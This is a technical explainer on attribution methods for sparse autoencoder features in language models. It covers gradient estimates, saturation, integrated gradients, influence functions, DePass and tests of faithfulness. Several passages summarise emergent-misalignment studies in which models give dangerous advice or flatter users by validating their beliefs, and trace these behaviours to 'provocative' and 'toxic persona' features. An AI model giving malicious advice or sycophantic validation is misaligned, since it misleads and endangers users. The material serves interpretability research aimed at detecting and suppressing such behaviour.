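This is the score for the probability of $C$ relative to $C'$. Suppose the advice feature has an excess of 6, with a gradient of $-0.30$ for the dangerous completion and $-0.28$ for a sensible one. Its scores are 1.8 and 1.68, a difference of 0.12. Suppose the recklessness feature has an excess of 3, with gradients of $-0.4$ and $+0.2$ for the same completions. Its scores are 1.2 and $-0.6$, a difference of 1.8. The advice feature therefore ranks above recklessness on the dangerous completion alone, but below it when ranked by the difference.

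Subtraction cancels whatever helps or hinders both completions equally, such as their shared topic, language and format, but not accidental differences between them. If the dangerous completion is also longer or more colloquial, features for those properties will score too. Averaging over many prompts and pairs reduces the effect of differences that vary from pair to pair, but the effect of a property that nearly always accompanies the behavior will remain.

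The difference also can't explain why the model gave the dangerous answer on one occasion and the sensible one on another, because the model and the prompt were the same both times and the answers differed only through chance in the sampling. The score estimates how much each feature shifted the odds towards the dangerous answer.

### Two case studies of misaligned models

Earlier OpenAI work, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found relevant features in a different way. It studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers compared a model before and after such training and selected the features whose activation had changed most. They then steered with each feature and had a language model grade the results. This method found influential features, above all a "toxic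 persona" feature that is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

The selection step is the weak point. Steering and grading are impractical to run on every feature, so a feature left out at this step is never tested. A large change in activation also need not affect the behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the features with the largest shifts and found that most had no apparent connection to alignment. They were for things like the structure of a conversation or particular tokens.

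Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the selection step with attribution. Their first model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference in attribution. Many of these had decoder directions close to the output vectors of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

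They tested both lists by steering with each feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model to see whether the answers improved and amplifying it in the aligned model to see whether the answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the completions. In both directions, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behavior, and its features had a larger average effect.

The second model sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate completions, the attribution list again did better than the activation list in both directions.

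The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. It was also the strongest feature on either list for steering the aligned model towards the bad behavior, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. In ordinary web text, it is most active on long political arguments. It promotes words like "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces inflammatory rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. The label is based more on what the feature produces than on what it detects, which matters for editing text.

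The result is surprising because flattering a user and giving malicious advice don't seem to have much in common, though both may involve overstatement. The pairs alone don't show whether the feature is tied to the behaviors or to their tone, because the subtraction doesn't remove a dramatic tone that usually accompanies the undesirable completion. The steering results are better evidence for a link with the behaviors, since amplifying the feature made the aligned model do more of what the grader was checking for.

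These studies support using attribution to shortlist features. They are weaker evidence that the scores measure contribution accurately, because steering an aligned model shows what a feature could cause rather than what it contributed to a particular output. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model comes closer to the definition, though it isn't the same as replacing the feature's level with its average. The attribution list's better result may also not be due to the gradient alone, because the activation list compares two models while the attribution list compares two completions of one model. Needing only one model is a practical advantage, since a suitable model for comparison often doesn't exist.

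### GradSAE

A more direct comparison comes from Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, who ranked the same features on the same inputs with and without the gradient. Their method, GradSAE, scores a feature by

$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\partial p}{\partial f_i(x_t)}\,f_i(x_t)$$

where $p$ is the model's score for its own answer, $f_i(x_t)$ is the feature's coefficient at token $t$, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the input. Despite its name, the method doesn't rank features by the gradient alone. It multiplies the gradient by the coefficient, so it belongs with the methods that estimate what did cause an output. It differs from the OpenAI score in using zero instead of the average as the baseline, and in using the real coefficients, so that inactive features score exactly zero. There is no second completion to subtract.

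Shu and colleagues tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases from short accompanying passages. They used an SAE with about 131,000 features on layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They set the top-ranked features to zero at every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly. For comparison, they also ranked features by their average coefficient over the input.

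| Features removed | Exact answers left, ranked by activation | Exact answers left, ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The last row corresponds to half of the roughly 103 features active on an average example. Removing the same number of features from the bottom of either ranking left about 98% of the answers intact. The top halves of the two rankings shared only about 18% of their features, so activation was a poor guide to which features mattered.

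Part of the reason is that the most active features barely change between questions about the same passage, even though the answers do, because the passage makes up most of the input. When features were ranked by activation, the top halves for different questions shared about 90% of their features, compared with about 50% when they were ranked by GradSAE.

GradSAE's advantage was larger in later layers. At layer 20, removing the top half of the features ranked by activation left 74% of the answers exact, compared with 9% when the features were ranked by GradSAE. The advantage was smaller in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where removing ten features left 80% of the answers exact with activation ranking and 58% with GradSAE.

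An answer that no longer matches exactly can still be right. At layer 20, the model's answers after GradSAE's removals still had an average word-overlap score of 38%, so many were partly right. Removing features at every token may also harm the model's general ability to answer questions, and the test doesn't separate this from the loss of the particular fact. But this problem affects both rankings, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

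Shu and colleagues had much less success with a second experiment, in which they inserted the top features from one question while the model answered another question about the same passage, to see whether it would give the first question's answer. The best word-overlap scores with that answer were about 10% for GradSAE's features and about 7% for the most active features. Inserting a feature that an answer depends on is usually not enough to recreate the answer elsewhere, even though removing the feature can destroy it.

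### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same between the feature's actual level and its average. Often it doesn't, because the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1 and is flat after $x=1$. The slope at 2 is zero, so a score based on it is also zero, even though the change in $x$ caused the entire rise.

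The same problem can arise when a language model is nearly certain of its next token. Suppose the completion is one token with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-2s})$, where $s$ is a single feature's excess over its average. At $s=3$ the probability is 0.998. Setting the feature to its average would lower the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69, which is the feature's true contribution. The slope of the loss at $s=3$ is only about $-0.005$, so the score is 0.015, nearly fifty times too small.

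In this example, subtracting the log-probability of a second completion solves the problem. If the only alternative is a token with probability $1-p$, the difference between the two log-probabilities is $2s$. The estimated difference of 6 equals the true one because $2s$ is linear in $s$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* likewise warns that a single log-probability can saturate. But subtraction removes this saturation only at the first token where the two completions diverge. Later tokens have different contexts, so their log-probabilities can saturate separately.

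Saturation can also occur inside the network. If one token already receives almost all the attention, a small change in the attention scores has almost no effect, even if completely removing what makes that token's score high would redirect the attention. *AtP* (2024) reports that this makes gradient estimates miss many important attention components. It instead calculates the change in the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. Gradient estimates could likewise underestimate features that act by directing attention.

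Integrated gradients reduce such errors by using the average slope along the path:

$$\delta^{\text{IG}}_{i,t}=-\left(\int_0^1 g_t(\alpha)\cdot d_i\;d\alpha\right)\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g_t(\alpha)$ is the gradient a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the average to the actual level. In the example with the near-certain token, the slopes at $s=0.5$, 1.5 and 2.5 are $-0.538$, $-0.095$ and $-0.013$. Their average magnitude times the excess of 3 is 0.65, close to 0.69, and ten evenly spaced points give 0.69. Marks and colleagues used ten points for features in the small model Pythia-70M. They found that the one-point estimate was good in most places but too low in the early layers, where integrated gradients improved it significantly.

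If only one feature moves along the path, the result equals the effect of replacing that feature, apart from the error of using finitely many points. But a separate path for every feature would take more computation than making the replacements directly, so the practical method moves many features at once and uses the same gradient computations for all of them. Each feature's score is then its share of the total effect of moving them all, not the effect of replacing that feature alone, as in the earlier example of $y=a^2b$.

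Averaging gradients along the path can also add noise. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examines this in image classifiers, with pixels as the inputs. In Inception-v3, on average, 90% of the output's total change occurred in the first 28% of the path. The rest of the path, where the output changed little, still had about two and a half times as much influence on the size of the scores as the first part. This was because individual pixels still had sizeable gradients there, which largely cancelled when added together. Pixel rankings based only on the first part of the path better predicted the effect of removing pixels.

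Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding a term for how the slope itself changes. This takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. They found that the largest error usually comes from the network after the component. For a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names, the correction raised the one-point estimate from 0.17 to 0.40, while the true effect was 0.77. The correction does little on a true plateau, where the slope is almost constant as well as almost zero. In the example with the near-certain token, it raises the score only from 0.015 to 0.06. For large changes, Zhang and Wang therefore divide the path into several steps and correct each one.

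Gradient estimates are often more accurate for individual features than for attention heads, because the error grows roughly with the square of the change, and one feature is usually a small part of an activation vector. On one simple task, Zhang and Wang found a correlation above 0.999 between the uncorrected estimates and the true effects for about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports more systematic tests, in which gradient scores predicted the direction of a feature's effect far more often than scores from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

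## Carrying credit from features back to input tokens

The credit a token receives through a feature is how much the token contributes to that feature multiplied by how strongly the feature affects the output. With gradient-based scores, these products add up to exactly the score the token would have without the SAE, if the sum includes the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

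### One path per active feature

Let $u_j$ be the embedding of token $j$, $x$ the activation vector at the SAE's layer, and $g$ the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to $x$. Gradient times input gives the token the score

$$A_j = g\cdot\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial u_j}\,u_j\Big)$$

The SAE splits the vector into $x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. The bias is constant, so only the features and the error change with the token. Substituting this sum into the score gives

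$$A_j=\sum_i (g\cdot d_i)\Big(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_j}\,u_j\Big)\;+\;g\cdot\Big(\frac{\partial e}{\partial u_j}\,u_j\Big)$$

In each term of the sum, the first factor is the output's sensitivity to feature $i$, and the second is the amount that token $j$ contributes to that feature. An inactive feature stays at zero under small changes, so its term vanishes. This leaves one path per active feature and one through the error.

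Suppose the output's sensitivity is 2 for one feature and $-1$ for another. Token A contributes 3 to the first feature and 1 to the second, and token B contributes 0 and 4. A small amount of credit also passes through the reconstruction error.

| Path | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Feature 2 | −1 × 1 = −1 | −1 × 4 = −4 |
| Both features | 5 | −4 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.4 | −0.2 |
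| All paths | 5.4 | −4.2 |

The last row equals ordinary gradient times input computed without an SAE. This holds for any dictionary, even one with random directions, because the error path includes whatever the features miss. Token scores summed over all paths will therefore always match ordinary gradient scores, so the match is no evidence that the features are meaningful.

The SAE shows which features produced each score. Token B lowers the output almost entirely through feature 2. A third token that added 2 to feature 1 and 4 to feature 2 would score $4-4=0$, so an ordinary heat map would leave it blank although it affects both features. The SAE also allows some paths to be kept and others discarded. Through feature 1 alone, the scores are 6 and 0, which correctly shows which tokens raised the output through that feature but not which tokens mattered overall.

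The same split works for integrated gradients because it holds at every point along the integration path. In a real transformer, each feature has a separate route at each token position, and the split is complete only if all information from the input passes through the activations the SAE is applied to. This is true of the residual stream, but an SAE on an MLP's output needs an extra term for the information that bypasses the MLP.

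The number of paths becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reduces this number by training SAEs on the average activation vector of a whole conversational turn, which loses detail about individual tokens.

Path scores add up because they are all slopes at the same point, but the effects of real interventions may not. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a steering test in which sums of single-feature effects left a residual of 0.64, and adding the effects of pairs reduced it to 0.39. In a separate comparison of six SAEs, reconstruction quality hardly predicted how well feature effects combined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly uses large first-order scores to choose what to check by ablation.

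### The path through the reconstruction error

The error path can be large even when the reconstruction error is small, so dropping it because it has no label can change the scores substantially. In the example above, dropping it only changes the scores from 5.4 and $-4.2$ to 5 and $-4$.

In the toy dictionary from the first section, TopK with $k=1$ rebuilds the vector $(3,3.5)$ from the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and leaves an error of length 0.3. Suppose token A supplied the 3, token B supplied the 3.5, and the output is 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. The tokens' ordinary scores are then 2.4 and $-2.1$. The output depends only on a direction perpendicular to the active feature's, so both scores pass entirely through the error, and both tokens would score zero if we kept only the feature path. The error is small only because the two tokens' contributions to it nearly cancel.

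Software can cause this loss silently. A common technique adds the error back as a constant, which leaves the model's output unchanged while gradients flow through the features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a splice with these two properties to score features, which doesn't require the error's own gradient. But if the backward pass continues to the tokens, no gradient can reach them through a constant error. Scoring the error separately, as Marks and colleagues do, solves this problem.

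### A classifier for cognitive impairment

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to explain diagnoses. Mamalakis and colleagues turned the records of 2,791 participants in ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, into text listing demographic details, vital signs and cognitive test results. Of the six language models they trained to classify these texts, ModernBERT did best, with 72% accuracy at separating patients from controls and 65% with three classes. They label the ADNI patients "Alzheimer's", but explain in the appendix that these patients had mild cognitive impairment, which can precede the disease.

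They attached a TopK SAE to ModernBERT's last layer, scored its features with six attribution methods, and carried the scores back to the input by

$$\Phi_k=\sum_i \psi_i\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_k}$$

where $\psi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $u_k$ is one number in the input embeddings. The sum covers only features, so it omits the error path.

The formula also gives a true path score only if $\psi_i$ is the output's sensitivity to the feature. Some of the six methods, such as gradient times activation, already multiply the sensitivity by the coefficient, which gives strongly active features extra weight. In the two-token example, if only the two tokens contribute to the features, the coefficients are 3 and 5, and gradient times activation gives the features 6 and $-5$. Using these as $\psi_i$ and multiplying by the input, as before, gives token A a score of $6\times3-5\times1=13$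 and token B a score of $-5\times4=-20$. Token B now appears more important than token A, although the feature paths gave token A a score of 5 and token B a score of $-4$.

An appendix describes the calculation as going from the features to the activation vector through the decoder directions, then to the input through the model's gradient. In general, this description agrees with the formula only if the SAE uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

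Mamalakis and colleagues mainly aimed for stable attribution scores. Because attribution methods often disagree, the team took a weighted average of the six methods' scores and trained a small transformer, the Transformer Explanation Optimizer (TEO), to approximate it. They measured stability by perturbing the input slightly, without changing the predicted class, and comparing the relative change in the scores with the relative change in the input. The table gives the worst case for patients and controls in the two-class task; lower numbers mean more stable scores.

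| Method | Without SAE | With SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 14.30 / 14.24 | 21.31 / 19.33 |
| Gradient times activation | 5.61 / 5.62 | 5.63 / 5.62 |
| TEO | 5.05 / 5.07 | 1.62 / 1.00 |

The SAE made activation scores less stable and left gradient scores almost unchanged. Layer conductance, a relative of integrated gradients, improved from 12.40 to 5.63 for patients but hardly changed for controls. Even the improved score only matched the gradient scores. TEO with the SAE was by far the most stable, but its training loss includes the stability measures used in the evaluation. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the SAE mainly helps learned attribution methods.

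Stable scores can still be wrong. A method that gave every record the same scores would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. TEO with the SAE was even more stable on BrainLat, a Latin American dataset that ModernBERT hadn't been trained on, but the scores there explained predictions that were little better than guesses. The classifier's accuracy was only about 55% on two equally large classes.

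Two versions of the method also emphasized different evidence for the patient group. TEO emphasized a questionnaire on daily activities, a word-list memory test and an animal-naming task. The version with an extra constraint on the pattern of scores emphasized a reading test, the same questionnaire and demographic details.

As an outside check, Mamalakis and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the highest-scoring half of the tokens and asked it which file came from patients. It succeeded in the two-class tasks with or without the SAE, but in the three-class task only the versions with the SAE gave useful results. GPT-5.1 can interpret test results and demographic details by itself, so this shows that the selected text was informative, not that ModernBERT relied on it. Removing the selected tokens and rerunning the classifier would test that reliance directly.

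### From a prediction to tokens in the training data

The tokens that explain a prediction can also lie in the examples a model learned from. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test question would change if one training example had slightly more weight:

$$I=-\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{train}}$$

Here $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's weights. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the whole training loss and accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. A negative $I$ means counting the example more heavily in training would lower the test loss.

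When a model learns to predict every next token, the training loss is a sum over tokens, so a training example's influence splits into one term per token. Earlier work treated each term as that token's influence. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) object in *Correcting Influence* that the split doesn't exist when a whole example has a single label, and that interpreting the terms this way treats tokens as independent although they are highly correlated. The split itself doesn't require independence, but each term measures the influence of learning to predict a token from everything before it, so the earlier tokens share in that influence.

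Yu and colleagues compute influence for SAE features instead. They insert an SAE at a middle layer and consider only the weights after it. For a training example with feature coefficients $r$, let $G(r)$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to those weights. They find a feature's share by multiplying its coefficient by the rate at which $G$ changes with that coefficient. Computing this directly takes a separate derivative pass for every feature.

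Their shortcut reverses the order of differentiation. They first compute $s=H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$, then the single number $P(r)=s\cdot G(r)$, and finally differentiate $P$ with respect to all the coefficients at once:

$$I_i=-\,r_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_i}$$

This works because differentiating with respect to the weights and then the coefficients gives the same result as the reverse order. For one pair of training and test examples, the time fell from about 40 seconds to 2.2 seconds on a model with 1 billion parameters, and from about 60 seconds to 4.4 seconds on one with 1.5 billion.

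The scores don't add up to the example's influence. Suppose the coefficients are $(2,1)$ and the later weights are $(1,1)$, so the model predicts 3. If the correct answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, then $G=(2,1)$. With $s=(0.5,1)$, $P$ is 2 and the example's influence is $-2$. The slopes of $P$ are 2.5 and 3, so the features' scores are $-5$ and $-3$, which total $-8$, four times the influence. Averaging the slopes as the coefficients rise from zero to their actual values would give scores of $-1.5$ and $-0.5$, which total $-2$. Yu and colleagues derive this averaged version first, then use the slope at the end point because it takes much less computation.

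They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. On OpenBookQA's science questions, inserting the SAE lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in the Llama model and 0.8 in the Qwen model. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so there is no error path to account for, but the scores apply to a slightly different model from the original.

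For each test question, Yu and colleagues ranked the features by their influence, averaged across the training examples whose gradients were most similar to the question's. The necessity test removed the top features while the model answered the question. At layer 10 of the Llama model, removing 10 features changed 38% of the OpenBookQA answers, and removing 100 changed 96%. At layer 13, the figures were 18% and 66%. The sufficiency test kept only the top features. In both tests, the influence ranking did better than ranking features by activation, by frequency or at random.

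These results support the feature rankings, but they don't test the claims about training data, because both interventions act on the test question. Testing those claims requires retraining, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) did in *Concept Influence*. They measured the influence of training examples on a concept direction, such as "evil", instead of on the loss for one test answer. When they retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the highest-scoring examples, it behaved less badly. However, their scores apply to whole examples, so token-level influence lacks a comparable test.

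The step from features to training tokens is also weaker than the chain rule. Yu and colleagues color each token by its most influential feature and set the intensity to that feature's coefficient at the token times the feature's influence. This shows where the feature is active, which can differ from its effective receptive field, as with activation maps of images. They acknowledge that the heat maps are derived projections and can blur cases where several correlated tokens activate one feature.

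One test question asked why the Earth's rotation makes Orion appear to move. The most influential training example asked when the rotation makes stars appear to move across the sky, and one feature highlighted "Earth rotating on its axis". Yu and colleagues interpret this as a shared concept, but the two questions also share many words, so simple word matching could also explain the influence.

The case for using features depends on their being more independent than tokens. With 16,384 features, about 99% of pairs had a correlation between -0.1 and 0.1, compared with 65% for the text embeddings. Sparsity explains part of this, since two features that are nearly always zero will seldom correlate strongly. With 2,048 features and the same number active, the share fell to 75%. Yu and colleagues admit that the features are only approximately independent, that some may mix several concepts, and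 that low correlation doesn't make them separate causes.

### Splitting the forward pass itself

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to input tokens without gradients. It represents every activation vector as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries these parts through the model. At the start, each position contains only its own token's part. Attention then mixes the parts using the weights from the ordinary run, which DePass holds fixed. At the last layer, each part contributes separately to the score of a possible next word, and the contributions add up exactly to the model's score. For "The capital of France is", DePass attributed 8.9 of the total score of 17.1 for "Paris" to "capital" and 5.1 to "France".

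An MLP neuron responds to the combined input from all the parts, so there is more than one way to divide its output into shares that sum exactly to the total. DePass uses a softmax, which gives each part a share proportional to $e^a$, where $a$ is its contribution to the neuron's input. If two tokens contribute 2 and 0 and the neuron's output is 6, they receive 5.3 and 0.7, although the second token contributed nothing. Hong and colleagues call the rule heuristic and justify it by its results. On factual prompts, masking the top 10% of tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 81% with this rule, compared with 65% and 59% for two linear rules.

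DePass can also trace an SAE feature back to input tokens. In a passage on climate change and urban planning, a climate-change feature of Llama-3.1-8B had a coefficient of 7.5 on the word "environmental". DePass attributed 9.4 to "climate", 21 tokens earlier, $-0.7$ to "environmental" itself, and smaller amounts to other tokens. Hong and colleagues present only a few such cases for SAE features.

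They tested the same idea more systematically with a probe, a direction trained to detect untruthful content. They gave models questions accompanied by false information, then masked either the tokens on which the probe was active or an equal number of tokens that DePass identified as the source of that activity. The false information lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on questions from CounterFact, a set of factual statements, from 58% to 10%. Masking the tokens where the probe was active raised accuracy to 26%, and masking the source tokens raised it to 43%. Masking the source tokens did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two Qwen models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

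DePass divides actual values instead of slopes, so its scores don't vanish when the output saturates. In tests on Llama-2-13B, masking its top-scoring tokens lowered the answer's probability more than masking those chosen by integrated gradients or other standard methods. When only the top-scoring tokens were kept, all the methods performed similarly.

DePass is limited by its fixed attention weights. One prompt that Hong and colleagues used introduces Eleanor and Deanna, then stops just before naming the person Eleanor gives a watermelon to. The second mention of Eleanor shows that the answer is "Deanna". If it does this by shifting attention away from the first mention, DePass gives it no credit for the shift. The attention-steering features that Liu and Deng describe could lose credit in the same way. Gradient paths include changes in attention, but only to first order.

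## Whether attribution scores predict what an intervention does

An attribution score predicts the effect of an intervention. If a feature has a score of 1.2 for a completion, replacing its level with its average should raise the loss by about 1.2. Faithfulness is the degree to which such predictions match the measured effects. Someone who turns a feature down to suppress a behavior needs the effect to be large and in the right direction.

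### Size and direction

A method can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. The toy example below compares the scores of four features with their measured effects in two imaginary models.

| Feature | Score | Effect in model 1 | Effect in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −8 | 1 |
| B | −3 | 6 | −2 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| D | −1 | 2 | −4 |

Researchers often compare such lists by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. In model 1, the sizes of the scores and effects have a rank correlation of 1, but every sign is wrong. In model 2, every sign is right, but the sizes have a rank correlation of −1. Model 1's scores would give a good shortlist of influential features, but anyone who used their signs to decide whether to increase or decrease a feature would push the output the wrong way.

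Direction has two common measures. The share of features whose score has the right sign is 100% in model 2. The rank correlation between signed scores and signed effects is only 0.6 there because it also depends on how the features are ordered.

Sign conventions cause errors too. Ablation removes a feature, so a positive score predicts a fall in the output, and researchers have to flip the sign of the measured change before comparing it with the score. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes test code that always steered in the positive direction, even though one test model's decoder direction pointed opposite to the feature it matched. Steering pushed the reconstruction into the range where a ReLU outputs zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero instead of positive.

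### Found by correlation, used by intervention

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen argue that the usual ways of finding features don't reveal what intervening on them will do. To find the features behind a behavior, researchers run many prompts and rank features by how their activity varies with the behavior. They may use correlations, differences between group averages, or probe weights. All these scores depend only on the activations and outputs that the prompts produced.

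Researchers then steer or ablate the features, which may move an activation vector to a value that no prompt has produced. Natural prompts vary the vectors only in some directions, so they don't show how the output responds to changes in other directions.

Suppose three prompts have activation vectors $(a,b)$ equal to $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and outputs 1, 2 and 3. The formulas $a$, $a+5b$ and $a-5b$ all fit these data perfectly, so every correlation or probe weight is the same for all three. But adding the decoder direction $(0.6,0.8)$ changes the output by 0.6, 4.6 and −3.4 respectively, so the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

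The general proof works the same way. It adds a linear term along a direction in which the observed vectors never differ. This term can give the slope in that direction any value without changing the output on any prompt.

The quantity that correlations fail to determine is what Guo and colleagues call intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ contains the activation vectors of a prompt, $F$ is the output, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit that the intervention makes, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. Steering adds a fixed step, while ablation makes an edit whose size varies between prompts. The formula is the usual first-order estimate, defined for a specific intervention. Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute it, so the argument doesn't imply that the effects can't be known.

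The claim about unvaried directions holds in the paper's own data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the activations in a group could differ along at most ten directions. The models' activation vectors have 768 to 4,096 numbers per token, and a typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the observed directions. However, this is largely because the groups were small, and Guo and colleagues note that the full population of prompts could vary in many more directions. The proof also allows response functions that trained networks may never learn. The practical case against correlations therefore depends more on a second result, which applies even when the prompts cover every direction.

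### Why a probe's prediction differs from the first-order effect

The slope of a linear probe fitted to a feature, multiplied by the average edit, gives a predicted change in the output. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between this prediction and the intervention attribution always splits into three terms.

The Stein residual arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's response around each prompt. The omitted-variable term arises because features that occur together in text don't change together when an intervention edits only one. This term also covers edits at tokens that the probe doesn't read. The edit-gradient covariance arises in ablation when the model is more, or less, sensitive to the feature on prompts with larger edits.

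The table gives a small example of each, based on the paper's own. The last column adds the actual average effect of the edit.

| Source of the gap | Output | Values on the prompts | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x^3$ | −1 and 1 | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $x_2$ | $x_1=x_2$ always | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
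| Edit-gradient covariance | $x^2/4$ | 0 and 2 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, ablation removes 2 where the slope is 1 and nothing where the slope is 0, so the average first-order effect is −1. The probe multiplies the average edit of −1 by its slope of 0.5, which gives −0.5. This happens to match the actual effect, while the first-order estimate is twice as large as the actual effect. The three terms explain the difference between the probe's estimate and the first-order effect, but only experiments can show whether the first-order effect is close to the actual effect.

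### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues used FDFI, a statistical test of feature importance that needs only activations and outputs, to select 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. They then ablated two of these features, one at a time, on this prompt.

Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the answer's probability only to 0.353. An edit a quarter as large, ablating the feature ranked 23rd, raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the answer's probability. On the paper's standardized scale, the gradient predicted log-probability changes of 0.012 for the first ablation and 0.224 for the second, close to the measured changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

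This example is an illustration rather than independent evidence, because Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results. Their selection rule required the features selected by attribution to have the larger effect, and only one combination of model and task qualified.

On the same task, summed gradient predictions failed for two sets of ten features on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The predictions were 0.176 and 0.316, but ablating the sets produced changes of −0.142 and −0.066. Predictions for the two single features remained accurate on this prompt, so accuracy for single features doesn't guarantee accuracy for a group.

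### Gradient and probe predictions in four models

The main experiment used four language models, each with one SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues ablated the FDFI-selected features one at a time and compared the measured change on each prompt with two predictions, one from the gradient for that prompt and one from a probe fitted at the prompt's final token. Errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

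| Model | Right sign, gradient / probe | Average error, gradient / probe | Correlation with the effect, gradient / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% / 21% | 0.026 / 0.329 | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% / 22% | 0.097 / 0.216 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% / 17% | 0.082 / 0.196 | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% / 35% | 0.009 / 0.308 | 0.97 / 0.42 |

The gradient accurately predicted the direction of the effects in all four models, but its correlation with the measured effects was much lower in the two Gemma models. High accuracy on direction therefore doesn't mean the predicted sizes are equally accurate.

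The probe's figures of 17% to 35% count a prediction of no change as a miss, so they don't mean that the probe usually predicted the wrong direction. It predicts no change whenever a feature is inactive at the final token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted little or no change for about 30% to 37% of feature-task combinations, although the first-order effect was not negligible. Probes that read the average over all prompt tokens largely avoided this problem, but they typically overstated the first-order effect by a factor of about 3 to 18, and their predictions had the opposite sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

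Guo and colleagues also tested steering and found that the gradient matched the measured response almost perfectly for very small steps. These steps changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and the definition of a gradient nearly guarantees a match at that scale.

Larger steps are a more informative test of the gradient. When the step equaled a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient had the right sign for about 95–98% of the features selected by FDFI, but was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of them. At five times the highest activation, that share rose to 65–74%.

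Rankings also became less reliable as steps grew. Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the largest gradient score also had the largest steering response in 28 combinations of model and task. The two matched in all 28 for steps of one standard deviation, in 16 for steps equal to the highest activation, and in 5 for steps five times that activation. Choosing a feature at random would produce a match in about 3. Some well-known demonstrations use steps too large for the estimate to work. For example, Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation.

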